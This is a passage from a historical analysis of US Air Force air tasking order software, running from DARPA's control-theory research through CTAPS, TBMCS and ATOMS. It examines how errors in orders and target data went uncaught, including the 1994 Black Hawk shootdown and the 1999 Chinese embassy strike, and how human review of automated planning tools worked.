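The second obstacle was that many of the models left out much of how real operations work, as McCorry and Morse admitted. The teams had concentrated first on understanding their algorithms. They still had to add supply limits, unreliable reports and enemy deception to the models, and then find a way to build a suitable model quickly for each new situation.

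### Whether a few figures amount to a review

A commander who sets the level of suppression, the acceptable losses and the penalty for changes has made real decisions about the plan. Commanders in 1991 did not read every line either, and the current attack plan briefing also covers broad proportions. A good chart is probably better than a list of missions for broad questions like these.

But a commander who looks at overall losses and chances of success is reviewing the policy behind the plan, and has not checked whether PINTO 21's coordinates are right, whether its tanker has enough fuel or whether the bridge is still a lawful target. One of the teams proposed choosing some actions to provoke the enemy and learn from the response. The commander would not know from the overall figures which missions these were, and the crews might not know either.

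An F-16 pilot can rely on the flight control system without reviewing every movement of the tail because engineers have tested it on the same type of aircraft, which obeys the same physics on every flight. That reliance is harder to justify in planning a battle because, as Jelinek pointed out, a control engineer can adjust a model to match an existing factory, but the commander's battle does not exist yet. The staff would rely on a new and untested model for every task. Someone below the commander would still have to check the entries and the estimates behind them, and these researchers did not work out who would do this or how long it would take.

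### What DARPA demonstrated and what came next

DARPA spent $20.9 million on the program in fiscal year 2000 and planned to spend $7 million in 2001, the program's last year. In its 2001 budget justification sheet, DARPA wrote that the final phase had "demonstrated the efficacy" of control theory as a basis for military command. The work listed for 2000 includes a model of air operations, experiments on stability, and an evaluation of software that assigned aircraft and planned their routes together. All of this took place in simulation. DARPA gave no figures for the improvement, and it had an incentive to report success because it was requesting its next budget.

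The program finished its experiments in 2001, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2002), which again describes an evaluation "via simulation" and lists no use by an air operations center. The same document does record operational use of other DARPA projects, such as Active Templates, a planning tool that special operations forces had used to prepare for operations in Afghanistan. The lack of a fielded system means that no staff ever tried to review a real order with these methods under the program. It does not mean that the program failed on its own terms, because McCorry and Morse had said from the start that they were doing research and not building prototypes.

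DARPA's next project, Man and Machine Command and Control, cost $10.5 million in 2001. Its description closely matches *Mixed Initiative Control of Automa-teams (MICA)* (2001), a DARPA call for proposals issued that April, so the two were probably the same line of work under different names. The contact for MICA was Major Sharon Heise, who had written the earlier overview of the JFACC program with Morse. DARPA offered about $65 million over four years and noted that researchers had so far built only simple controllers with one or two levels.

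MICA dealt with teams of semi-autonomous vehicles, mostly drones, under human supervision. The first tests were to involve two to five teams of five to ten vehicles each, and later tests up to ten teams of 20 to 30. DARPA scheduled a software demonstration for April 2004 and a small demonstration with real hardware for June 2005. The call for proposals does not mention the air tasking order.

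## The Theater Battle Management Core System, 1995 to 2015

While DARPA's researchers tested their controllers in simulations, air operations centers produced real orders with much simpler software. For most of the 1990s the centers used the Contingency Theater Automated Planning System (CTAPS), and from 2000 its successor, the Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS). Both systems stored the information for an order, formatted the order and sent it to the units. TBMCS also ran some checks, but people still decided which aircraft would attack which target and when.

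### From CTAPS to TBMCS

CTAPS was the Air Force's fourth attempt since 1971 to modernize its mobile headquarters. *An Independent Evaluation of Information Systems Support* (Kincaid and Poligala, 1993) describes the old headquarters as inflatable shelters that needed 35 trucks to move. Its computers did not share data, so staff had to type the same information more than once. The first modernization program cost $80 million over eight years and achieved almost nothing. The second produced CAFMS, which staff in Riyadh used in 1991. The third tried to replace the shelters but ended in 1987, the year CTAPS began.

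The CTAPS developers wanted to deliver about 80 percent of a solution quickly and then improve it in response to users' comments. They moved CAFMS, which generated the order, onto newer computers and added programs for planning airspace and evaluating routes. In April 1992, the Joint Staff chose CTAPS for any future air component commander's headquarters. CTAPS also fixed the Navy's delivery problem. By early 1998, every carrier air wing had CTAPS terminals and could receive the order by satellite, according to Route Fifty's *DOD task order system is ready for Iraq air strikes*.

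In 1995, the Air Force gave Lockheed Martin a five-year, $150 million contract for TBMCS, which would merge CTAPS with two other systems, one for air bases and one for intelligence. *Theater Battle Management Core System* (Collens 2005) reports that months after awarding the contract, the government told Lockheed to fix and deliver CTAPS first, which delayed TBMCS by three years and used up 70 percent of its budget.

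TBMCS contained 76 applications, 64 connections to outside systems and more than 5 million lines of code. About 90 percent of it consisted of third-party products or government-supplied equipment, so Lockheed was responsible for the performance of many products it could not change. The Air Force regarded TBMCS as a modernization of existing systems, so it did not write a formal statement of requirements. The unwritten rule was that TBMCS should perform at least as well as the systems it replaced. Under that rule, an air tasking order could contain as many errors as one produced with CTAPS.

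### Following one mission

The table below follows PINTO 21, the invented flight of four F-16s, through the system as it worked in about 2003. By then, planners had a new program, the master air attack plan toolkit, which Space Daily's *Software Improves Accuracy, Quickens Air War Planning* (2003) describes. The steps for airspace and conflicts come from Wathen's *The Miracle of Operation Iraqi Freedom Airspace Management*, and the last step comes from *Global Command and Control System*, by the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E).

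| Step | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| List the target | Stored the bridge's position and description | Found the bridge, entered it and ranked it against other targets |
| Build the strike package | Showed the bridge on a map beside lists of available aircraft and bombs, and subtracted each aircraft as planners assigned it | Chose the F-16s, bombs, escorts and jammers, and set the time |
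| Review the attack plan | Played an animation in which each flight took off on schedule and moved at a realistic speed | Watched for problems; the commander approved the plan |
| Write the order | Took entries from the databases and indicated whether each mission was valid | Added missing details and corrected invalid missions |
| Plan the airspace | Stored the routes and reserved blocks and combined them into an order | Designed them and chose which ones to use each day |
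| Look for conflicts | Estimated takeoff times and routes, and raised an alert for each possible conflict | Decided which alerts to investigate and how to resolve them |
| Publish the order | Sent it out and separated it into entries that each wing's software could use | Released the order; the squadron planned its flight |

TBMCS replaced the long printouts of 1991. A wing's own computers could pick out the relevant lines of the air tasking order and search it for the rest of a strike package.

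Some descriptions of these systems suggest that they did much more. A 1998 Route Fifty article said planners would use CTAPS "to pick daily targets". *Theater Battle Management Core System Systems Engineering Case Study* (Collens and Krause, 2005), an official history, describes TBMCS as performing "automated air battle planning". Lieutenant Colonel Douglas Combs, who worked on the toolkit, told Space Daily that it was "basically taking the human out of the loop". But according to the same article, planners built the packages themselves by dragging aircraft and bombs from one menu to another.

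None of these accounts describes TBMCS choosing a target or assigning an aircraft by itself. Mobility Engineering's *Dynamic Air Battle Planning* (2006) calls the creation of an order "manually intensive". According to the article, the software used linear programming, a mathematical method that can test whether a set of quantities stays within fixed limits, but it only indicated whether a proposed mission was valid. If a planner assigned four F-16s from a squadron that had three left, the mission would break a limit, but the software could not identify a better option, such as two bombers from another base. The article describes products meant to fill this gap, which was a reason to emphasize it, but its account matches what the toolkit's own developers described.

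### Two databases that could disagree

Planners in the Gulf War and the Balkans had used grease pencils, paper maps and sticky notes, and producing the order had then taken a lot of typing. Colonel Jon Krenkel, who commanded the unit that developed the toolkit, called this process "very prone to error" in Route Fifty's *Service takes aim with air-planning app* (2003). The toolkit instead took its information directly from databases. Combs argued that if an entry was "correct in the database, then it is correct on the other end".

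Taking entries from a database prevents many copying errors. If planners in Riyadh had changed the F-16s' target on January 20, 1991, in a shared database instead of in pencil, the order would probably have included the new target. But the software also copies wrong entries, and it removes the retyping that required someone to read each line.

TBMCS also had two main databases, one for air operations and one for intelligence. Collens writes that they followed different standards and were updated on different schedules. He does not specify how the standards differed or connect the mismatch to any particular error in an order. The following two invented examples show how it could cause such an error.

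In the first case, both databases give the latitude of PINTO 21's bridge as 35°18′ north. An analyst then discovers that the correct figure is 35°13′. The air operations database receives corrections from the intelligence database only at 18:00.

| Time | Event | Intelligence database | Air operations database | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Work begins | 35°18′ | 35°18′ | Not yet written |
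| 10:00 | Analyst corrects the target | 35°13′ | 35°18′ | Not yet written |
| 11:00 | Planner assigns PINTO 21 | 35°13′ | 35°18′ | 35°18′ |
| 14:00 | Staff publish the order | 35°13′ | 35°18′ | 35°18′ |
| 18:00 | Scheduled update | 35°13′ | 35°13′ | 35°18′ |

The published order is wrong by five nautical miles. The latitude is correctly formatted, and the mission is valid because the squadron has the aircraft and bombs. A program that compared the order with the air operations database at 14:00 would find no mismatch. The same comparison after 18:00 would reveal the error, but someone would have to think to run it again, and the order would already have been out for four hours.

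In the second example, one database stores latitude in degrees, minutes and seconds, and the other in degrees and decimal minutes. A program that failed to convert between them could read 35°18′30″ as 35°18.30′, which is 0.2 nautical miles, or about 370 meters, south of the correct point. A format check would catch some errors in the opposite direction. For example, it would reject 35°18.75′ misread as 35°18′75″, because seconds only go up to 59. However, 60 of the 100 possible pairs of decimal digits are also valid seconds, so most of these errors would pass.

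A crew studying a photograph of the target might notice either error. In the first case, though, the photograph might show the wrong bridge.

### Why TBMCS failed its tests

TBMCS failed its first operational test in March 1999. Lockheed and the Air Force already knew it was not ready, but commanders in the field wanted it quickly. Air Force leaders had hoped to use the test only to find out how mature the system was, while the joint test officials insisted on a pass-or-fail result.

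Lockheed's own tests had been much easier because they involved far fewer simultaneous users and did not run the system's processes at the same time. At its plant, Lockheed could not connect TBMCS to the real outside systems, so it tested each connection with known inputs and outputs. Some of these connections then failed in the operational test.

In September 1999, the users cut the functions required of TBMCS to five essential ones, which Collens does not name. A second test began in January 2000 but was suspended because of a new problem. Earlier tests had missed it because nobody had run TBMCS at the rhythm of a real air operations center, with several orders in progress at once. The targeting cell in Riyadh had made a similar mistake in January 1991, when it practiced making an order without the rest of the center.

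The program office wrote new tests that reproduced this daily rhythm, and TBMCS passed in July 2000. The military approved it for use that October.

TBMCS could pass its tests and still have unreliable data. *Pentagon finds holes in DMS* (Seffers, 2001) summarizes the Pentagon's report on systems tested during 2000. Testers had found more than 500 deficiencies in TBMCS, mainly in data integrity and in getting the air battle plan to other parts of the system on time. Data integrity faults can leave information incomplete or inconsistent as it is stored and moved, so they could affect the contents of an order. Seffers does not say how many of the deficiencies were serious or how many remained after July. Collens, who is generally positive about the later versions, writes that pressure from users "basically forced relaxation of test criteria". He also reports that a major fault in the intelligence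 database was found only in operational testing and delayed the program by eight months.

### Training the operators

*Theater Battle Management Core System*, a presentation by the program's training and test managers (Zaharee and Crocco, 2002), reviews how people learned to use the software. The training covered 2,140 tasks at levels from headquarters to individual bases. Operators averaged about 55 percent on a test before the course and about 88 percent after it.

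Students in the course also rated their own ability to perform 66 operations and planning tasks. In 52 percent of the responses, they said they could do the task without help, and in another 39 percent, they said they could do it with on-screen help or with someone looking over their shoulder. These figures are rough, because fewer than half of the possible responses were received and students may have judged themselves generously. They suggest that many newly trained operators would have needed help with some of their work. A colleague might not have had time to help during a late-night rush to finish an order.

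Some students arrived with a negative opinion of TBMCS or its manufacturer, and many disliked teaching themselves from web pages. The program office had to bring back instructors at considerable expense. Zaharee and Crocco also noted that the program had no system for certifying operators. A center could therefore have two people with very different abilities in the same job, and no certificate to show which of them needed closer supervision.

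### Sticky notes in Afghanistan

The war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, a year after TBMCS was approved. The program office supplied equipment, training and on-site help. In November 2002, a Pentagon board made TBMCS the official system for all American commanders conducting air operations, according to Nextgov's *Air combat C2 made easier* (2002).

Yet Route Fifty reported in March 2003 that the planners for Afghanistan had still been using large maps and sticky notes until the toolkit arrived in December 2002. TBMCS could process an order after planners had made the main decisions, but it evidently gave them too little help in making those decisions. Krenkel described the toolkit in the Route Fifty article as a success in Afghanistan, but he had said in the Space Daily article of February 21 that a war in Iraq would be its first use in combat. The staff may have installed the toolkit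 in December without yet using it to plan attacks, or one of the articles may be wrong.

At an exercise in Nevada in 2002, the toolkit's developers tried to shorten the planning cycle. Staff had previously spent 12 hours on the attack plan and another 12 on the order. By the end of the exercise, they were working on both at once and finishing in about eight hours.

This is a large saving, although the figure comes from the developers and neither article gives an error count. Overlapping the two stages may also weaken the commander's review. If staff produce parts of the order while others are still planning the attacks, they are working on missions the commander has not yet approved. If the commander then rejects a mission, staff have to remove it from an order that may already have tankers and jammers assigned.

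### More alerts than the staff could resolve

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a much larger test. Wathen counts 41,404 sorties by 1,801 aircraft in 30 days, from March 19 to April 18. That is about 1,380 a day, roughly half the daily average planners scheduled in 1991. His account relies on Air Force statistics and interviews with planners and technical staff in the summer of 2004, so it is fairly good evidence of how TBMCS worked in use.

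Major Mike Grogan, an airspace planner, drew up about 1,800 control measures, such as routes, altitude limits and reserved blocks. Each day's airspace control order contained an average of 1,200 of them, and the staff changed it an average of 12 times a day. When the staff first loaded the measures, the number of them slowed TBMCS, and contractors had to install a patch.

Once the staff had loaded the air tasking order, TBMCS checked it for conflicts. Wathen calls this check "rudimentary" because it depended on estimated launch times and routes. TBMCS had to make these estimates before the crews had planned their routes. Suppose it estimated that PINTO 21 would fly straight from its base to the bridge, but the crews planned to go around a missile site. TBMCS could then warn of a false conflict on the straight route and miss a real one on the way around.

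The check produced so many alerts that the staff found it virtually impossible to resolve them all. Wathen does not give the number. At two minutes per alert, one person could resolve 360 in a 12-hour shift, or about one alert for every four sorties on an average day. Many alerts would probably take longer, because resolving one may require calling two units, and the resulting change may create another conflict.

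TBMCS had therefore automated the search for conflicts, but the staff did not have enough time to deal with the results. They had to leave some alerts unresolved, and Wathen does not describe how they chose which ones. A ranking like INSPECT's might have helped, but only if the software could distinguish a near-certain collision from two vague estimates that happened to cross.

Few controllers over Iraq could direct aircraft individually, so crews relied heavily on the design of the airspace to avoid each other, following assigned routes, altitudes and times. The planners had laid out refueling areas along the borders, with separate "driveways" for aircraft entering and leaving them. Wathen judged that this system worked, but he gave much of the credit to favorable conditions: nearly a year to prepare, recent practice in Afghanistan, and plenty of airspace and fuel. A staff using the same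 software with only a week to prepare could not expect to do as well.

Planners could also use the animation in the attack plan toolkit to find conflicts, such as PINTO 21 reaching the bridge before its jammers. But if each of the 1,380 daily sorties lasted three hours, about 170 aircraft would be on the screen at any moment. A planner could follow one package or look for crowded areas, but could not watch every flight.

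### What stayed outside the system

TBMCS could compare only the missions in its files, so even a perfect conflict check would have missed any mission that nobody had entered. The Army often decided to fire its long-range missiles after the order was already in effect, so those launches were not in the files when the staff ran the check. Special operations forces sometimes kept their movements secret even from other planners. In one case, the flight path of several Tomahawk cruise missiles passed directly through an area where special operations forces were working without the planners' knowledge. The missiles did not hit them.

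The headquarters in Illinois that controlled airlift missions used a system that was not compatible with TBMCS. Early in the war, staff therefore typed its missions into the order by hand, which brought back the risk of copying errors that the toolkit's developers wanted to eliminate. Technicians later wrote a patch that could transfer four kinds of airlift message. Some crews had also taken off from distant bases before the staff changed the order, so the changes had to reach them in flight through the Illinois headquarters.

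The airspace control order led to another workaround. Crews received it as pages of latitudes and longitudes, which are hard to picture, so staff at the air operations center began copying images of the routes from a mapping program called FalconView into emails and classified web pages. Most crews found the maps indispensable, and Wathen recommended making them a standard product of TBMCS.

But the maps created a second version of the airspace control order. The order changed an average of 12 times a day, so a new map could be out of date in about two hours. Air Mobility Command, which runs the airlift fleet, complained that the staff sent many route changes by email instead of through the official orders, and its crews around the world often could not open the classified web pages. The targeting cell's telephone calls had caused similar trouble in 1991.

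Major John Shafer, who managed the program, gave a more favorable account in Paone's *Air battle management system honored*. He said TBMCS ran at 150 percent of its intended capacity during the invasion and "exceeded expectations". More than 1,000 people retrieved data through its web servers, which let them see and sort information without special computers or formal training. This is not a neutral assessment, because Shafer managed the program and the article announced an award for it, but it is compatible with Wathen's account. A system can keep running under a heavy load and give many people access to the plan while its staff leave conflict alerts unresolved.

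### The verdict of 2005

The trouble with the intelligence data continued after the invasion. In 2003, DOT&E reported that older versions of TBMCS were working well in the field, but judged a new version, 1.1.2, neither effective nor suitable because its intelligence server made the system respond slowly. DOT&E wanted the Air Force to fix the server before putting the new version into use.

The next version, 1.1.3, did better. In February 2005, Air Force testers found nine significant problems in how other systems exchanged information with TBMCS. The developers fixed all nine, and the testers confirmed the fixes by May. DOT&E's *Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS)* concluded that version 1.1.3 was effective, suitable with some exceptions, and survivable.

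This is good evidence that centers could use TBMCS to build and distribute orders. It provides little evidence about the orders' accuracy, because the published assessment does not report how many errors they contained or how many the software caught. A test with planted errors would have measured this, as it would have for INSPECT.

Two years later, the Air Force tested a direct link between TBMCS and a new airlift system, which would reduce the need to retype missions by hand, as staff had done in 2003. The airlift system held unclassified information and TBMCS held secret information, so in normal use a security barrier had to stand between them. The testers had connected the systems only at the secret level, and DOT&E's *Theater Battle Management Core Systems (TBMCS)* noted that the link still needed a test with the barrier in place to confirm that both databases would contain the same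 missions.

### The attempt to replace the order-writing software

In December 2012, Lockheed began work on the Air Tasking Order Management System (ATOMS). According to AFCEA's *U.S. Air Force Races to Modernize Critical Battle Control System*, ATOMS would replace TBMCS's Theater Air Planner, its program for replanning missions during execution, and its attack plan toolkit. Captain Scott Gross, the program manager, compared TBMCS to a DOS computer and ATOMS to Microsoft Windows. The Air Force expected to finish the upgrade by March 2015.

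A Lockheed manager said that ATOMS "automates all of the command and control" for planning, executing and assessing air operations. The AFCEA article describes more modest features, including drag-and-drop menus, commercial maps, web access and easier data sharing. The developers also promised automated tasks that would save time, but the article does not identify any that would choose targets or assign aircraft. Better data sharing could have reduced mismatches between databases, while the new interface would mainly have helped staff enter and change missions faster.

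The developers planned three releases and asked military users to assess the software about once a month. This was a sensible response to the failures of 1999 and 2000, when serious faults had appeared only in the final tests. The developers intended the first release only for finding problems and did not plan to field it.

The Pentagon canceled the larger modernization program in 2018, including the part meant to upgrade TBMCS, as DOT&E later reported. The Air Force then turned to its own software developers for the replacement. In June 2024, nine years after ATOMS was due, the Air Force's manual for air operations centers still described technicians producing the order in TBMCS.

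## Accidents and wrong strikes traced to the order and its inputs, 1994 to 2003

Accident investigations can show why nobody caught a particular error in an order, because investigators start with a known disaster and work back to what was in the order and who had seen it. They cannot show how often orders are wrong, since few people investigate a mistake that does no harm. The published tests of TBMCS do not show how many errors its orders contained either. In the two cases with the closest links to the order or its target list, a shootdown over Iraq in 1994 and the bombing of an embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the order's length was at most a minor reason that nobody caught the error.

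### Two helicopters listed "as required"

After the Gulf War, American, British, French and Turkish aircraft enforced a no-fly zone against the Iraqi air force in northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On April 14, 1994, two U.S. Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling the zone shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The lead pilot had mistaken them for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq also flew. An Air Force accident board investigated, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, later reviewed the board's findings.

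The helicopters appeared in the air tasking order, but their entry had the words "as required" where other aircraft had flying times, because the Army's schedule was uncertain, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident* reprints a statement of opinion on the causes by the board's president, Major General James Andrus, who wrote that the air component's staff had neither requested nor received timely details of the flights. Other crews normally learned the helicopters' routes and times only when an AWACS, a radar plane that directs other aircraft, passed on what the helicopter crews had reported by radio. On April 14, the AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawks had left the town of Zakhu and were flying deeper into the zone, but did not tell the F-15 pilots.

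Part of the problem was timing. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes that the planning cell published the next day's order at about 11:30 and distributed it by late afternoon. Staff put later changes in a separate directive and attached it to the order before the morning's flights. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, explains that the Army's weekly helicopter schedules were too incomplete for planning and its daily reports came too late for the next day's order. The directive might have carried the missing details, but the Army had no procedure for sending its daily reports to the air staff. A reorganization in 1991 had removed the person who handled communication between the two headquarters, and nobody had taken over the job.

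### Squadrons with different information

Some F-16 pilots had the helicopters' schedules. F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet a Black Hawk, so the head of one F-16 squadron made a special effort to get the Army's flight information, and his pilots received it with their daily orders. The F-15s did not fly such low missions, and their squadron's head did not make the same effort.

Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, who commanded the whole operation, flew with the F-16 squadron. He saw the helicopter schedules at its briefings and assumed that every squadron had them, but only the F-16 squadron had arranged to get the extra information. A program could have quickly found the difference between the two squadrons' copies, but someone would first have had to suspect that they differed.

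Leveson and colleagues and GAO describe several other gaps between what one group knew and what another had been told:

| Information | What existed | Who went without it | Would a full reading of the orders have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter flight times | "As required" in the order; schedules in the F-16 squadron's copies | F-15 pilots | It would have shown that the times were missing, but not what they were |
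| Identification code for the no-fly zone | One code for Turkey and another for the zone | Black Hawk crews | Yes, if the crews' copy listed both codes |
| Permission to enter early | An exception that let helicopters fly in before fighters had searched the zone | F-15 pilots | No; the airspace control order required the search to come first |
| Radio settings | A list of aircraft without the newest anti-jamming radios, which omitted Black Hawks | F-15 pilots | Only if the reader knew which radios the Black Hawks had |

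The operation was small by Gulf War standards, with a typical daily package of 30 to 40 fighters and some supporting aircraft. At 30 seconds per aircraft, a person could read the entries for 40 fighters in 20 minutes. A careful reader would have noticed "as required" and might have concluded that friendly helicopters could be in the zone at any time. That would have been a useful warning, but the reader still could not have learned where the Black Hawks would be that morning.

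A check for airspace conflicts would probably have found nothing wrong, because the airspace control order kept fighters above 10,000 feet and helicopters below 400. That separation was a good way to prevent collisions, but it did not help a fighter pilot who came down to identify an unknown aircraft.

Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders had helicopter flight times added to the order. This fixed the most obvious omission, but precise times can also mislead. If the order had shown the Black Hawks back in Turkey by 10:00 and they were still in Iraq at 10:30, an F-15 pilot might have been even more certain that the helicopters ahead were hostile. Commanders also made two changes that would help even if the order was wrong. They had white stripes painted on the Black Hawks' rotor blades, and they had radios installed in the helicopters that could reach the fighters.

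### Identification codes

Each aircraft's transponder could answer an electronic query in several modes. Mode I used a code that many aircraft shared, Mode II used a code specific to one aircraft, and Mode IV was encrypted. On the day of the shootdown, the Mode I code was 42 over Turkey and 52 inside the no-fly zone. The Black Hawk crews kept using 42 after they entered Iraq. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

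Andrus concluded that the F-15s got no Mode I response because of the wrong code. GAO disagreed, relying on an Air Force analysis of the settings the lead pilot said he had used. According to that analysis, some of his queries should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. Nobody has established why they did not. On Mode IV, the lead pilot got a friendly response for about a second and then nothing, which is also unexplained.

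The air tasking order listed the correct Mode II codes for the Black Hawks, which were transmitting them, and the AWACS was receiving the signals. The airspace control order named Modes II and IV as the primary means of identifying friendly aircraft, but the F-15 lead pilot had said in his preflight briefing that the fighters would use Modes I and IV. Correcting the helicopters' Mode I code during review would have removed a real fault, but GAO's finding makes it doubtful that this alone would have prevented the shootdown.

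The airspace control order required crews to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the airborne command element, an officer aboard the AWACS who represented the air commander. The accident board had evidence that both F-15 pilots had read the order's two volumes. About a week before the accident, after F-15 pilots at first ignored the officer's instruction to break off an intercept, the director of operations had told their representative that the officer's word was final. On April 14, the pilots reported their radar contacts to the AWACS controllers but did not contact the officer directly. He knew about the intercept and did not expect them to fire so quickly. GAO thought it was hard to predict whether a direct call would have changed the outcome.

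The missing flight times were only one of many causes. An official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 separate mistakes, and Andrus described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance and ended with the pilots' failure to identify the helicopters. The evidence about the documents is strong, since the board collected 25 volumes of it and GAO interviewed more than 160 people. The pilots' reasons are less certain because they gave much of their testimony while facing possible criminal charges, and the lead pilot's account of his electronic queries changed between the day of the shootdown and his testimony nine days later.

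### The embassy in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 yards away, according to *CIA Picked One NATO Target, Led To Embassy Hit* (Zakaria, 1999). CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the headquarters was the only target his agency had nominated in the 11-week campaign.

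American officials said that the CIA had the directorate's street address but needed coordinates for the attack. An intelligence officer estimated the building's position by comparing it with known addresses on a parallel street. He had adapted the method from land navigation, where an approximate position is often good enough. The maps he used showed neither the directorate nor the embassy's current location. He identified the wrong building, which the CIA passed to the military as a target.

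*CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* (Tenet, 1999) describes two further failures that kept the mistake on the target list. The CIA had no guidelines for officers working on targets, so no established process required them to use all the agency's resources to examine the choice. Database shortcomings and procedural errors also kept anyone from discovering that the directorate's location was wrong or that the embassy was there. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases used to check for sensitive sites still had its old address in another part of the city, so a search for embassies near the aim point would have found none.

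The Independent reported that officials blamed a failure to update the Pentagon's mapping, but an officer had also mislocated the directorate. Without that mistake, the embassy's outdated entry would have done no harm that night. A search for nearby embassies would probably have exposed the bad location if the entry had been current.

Reading the whole air tasking order would not have exposed the error. The target was plausible, and its coordinates could be well formed and match the target list exactly. The three hundred yards between the embassy and the directorate is about nine seconds of latitude, but the invented order for PINTO 21 gives its bridge's position only to the nearest minute. At that precision, the two buildings could have had identical coordinates. A crew dropping satellite-guided bombs would also have had little chance to notice that the building at the aim point was an embassy.

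This account comes from the government that dropped the bombs. Pickering presented the American explanation to the Chinese government in June (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999), but The New York Times reported that the Pentagon's explanation did little to satisfy Chinese officials, many of whom suspected a deliberate attack. Tenet's admissions embarrassed the CIA, which makes them somewhat more credible, though a government hiding a deliberate attack would also have called it a mistake. Even so, the failure he described is realistic, and it shows how several reviews can give little more protection than one.

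### Repeated review and independent review

A review is independent if at least one reviewer uses a source that could be right when the other sources are wrong. Having more people check the same item against the same information only repeats the review. Asking a higher headquarters to look at a target therefore makes the review independent only if that headquarters has or obtains other information.

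The difference can be large. Suppose a target has the wrong coordinates, and there is a 95 percent chance that the shared database contains the information needed to reveal this. A reviewer with the right information still overlooks the error 20 percent of the time. If the reviewers' lapses are unrelated, and a separate source is as good as the database but fails for unrelated reasons, the results are:

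| Review | Calculation | Chance that the error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer using the database | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 | 24% |
| Three reviewers using the database | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2³ | 5.8% |
| Four reviewers using the database | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁴ | 5.2% |
| Three using the database and one using a separate source | 0.0576 × 0.24 | 1.4% |

A fourth reviewer using the same database barely helps, and adding more cannot bring the figure below 5 percent. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because a person who knows that three colleagues have approved a target may look less carefully.

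Software that compares an order with the database its entries came from also repeats the same review, so it would have approved the embassy's coordinates every time. Anyone who had visited the Chinese embassy since 1996 could have provided a simple independent check by pointing to it on a map, but reviewers would have needed a reason to ask, since they thought the target was an arms agency.

The CIA's inspector general found that an analyst had raised concerns before the Chinese embassy was bombed and that they went unheeded, according to The New York Times. The AWACS crew in 1994 also had information that the F-15 pilots lacked. Such information can prevent a wrong strike only if it reaches someone who can stop the attack in time. In *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999), John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, promised to change the targeting procedures.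 To prevent a similar mistake, the changes would have to provide both better sources and a quick way to halt an attack when someone has a serious doubt.

### Two accidents with weaker links to the order

On April 17, 2002, an American F-16 pilot bombed Canadian soldiers who were training at night at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar in Afghanistan, and killed four of them. Neither he nor the other pilot in his flight knew about the exercise, and they took the soldiers' gunfire for an attack. The American-led investigation mainly blamed the two pilots for lacking flight discipline and breaking the rules of engagement, and it found contributing failures in their chain of command. The special instructions cover those rules, so this was largely a failure to follow guidance the pilots already had. Knowing about the exercise would very likely have helped, but the pilots could have learned of it by rereading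 the order only if someone had included it.

In March and April 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. If the equipment could not transmit the aircraft's transponder code, listing the correct code in the order would have done little to protect it. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew had less outside information to check the computer's classification against before firing.

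## Tools that propose assignments and the people who check them, 2004 to 2022

For most of its time in service, TBMCS recorded assignments that planners had already made. By about 2012, developers were adding tools that proposed assignments, and a DARPA program later produced software that could write an entire air tasking order in seconds. A planner who picks four F-16s to attack a bridge has usually considered some alternatives, but one who accepts that choice from software may not have, so the person checking the order has to consider more of them.

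### Suggesting aircraft for one task

The Intelligent Pairing Assistant (IPA), an addition to the master air attack plan toolkit, helped with requests for reconnaissance. In *Deploying an Intelligent Pairing Assistant for Air Operation Centers*, Ludwig, Presnell and colleagues write that aircraft already flying nearby can often do the reconnaissance on their way home, without the need to send a drone, but that hurried planners overlook such chances.

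For each request, IPA went through the missions already in the plan and filled in a table. The main columns showed whether the mission could reach the place in time, whether its aircraft had the right sensor and enough fuel, and how many minutes the detour would add.

Suppose that PINTO 21, the invented flight of four F-16s, leaves its bridge and passes a waypoint at 0325Z, with the next waypoint 150 nautical miles away. Someone wants a picture of a rail yard between 0330Z and 0350Z. The yard is 90 miles from the first waypoint and 80 from the second, so the detour adds 20 miles, or two and a half minutes at eight miles a minute. PINTO 21 would reach the yard at about 0336Z. IPA would mark the yard as reachable but the fuel as unknown, because PINTO 21 needs a tanker and the tool did not try to work out the complications of refueling.

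IPA made these judgments with if-then rules based on strategies planners already used. A planner could point at a result to see how the program had reached it. Experienced planners disagreed about which mission was best, so the developers sorted the table by sensor, fuel and added minutes, and let users re-sort it.

Before submitting IPA for formal testing, the developers had three experts try it. All three worked for the company that developed the toolkit, and two had already evaluated a prototype. The session assessed whether the experts understood and liked the tool, so it produced no error rates. Mistakes in the test data kept some calculations from working properly. The experts asked for changes, and the developers made all of them.

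Two of the changes affected what a planner could check. The experts wanted to drop the sensor column, partly because air operations centers did not always enter sensor data reliably. This was reasonable, since wrong data is worse than none. But a mission without a suitable camera could now appear near the top of the list. The experts also found question marks confusing, so the developers replaced them with a yellow warning symbol when a fuel calculation was uncertain. A planner who saw the symbol had to find out whether the program had found a problem or lacked information.

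In later tests at Langley Air Force Base, planners reported that IPA shortened the search for suitable missions, and the developers expected it to go into the next release of the toolkit. Ludwig and colleagues give no figure for the time saved or for how often the top suggestion was a bad one. Even so, a planner could review IPA's work fairly easily, because each suggestion concerned one task and came with a handful of figures, and the planner still had to make the assignment.

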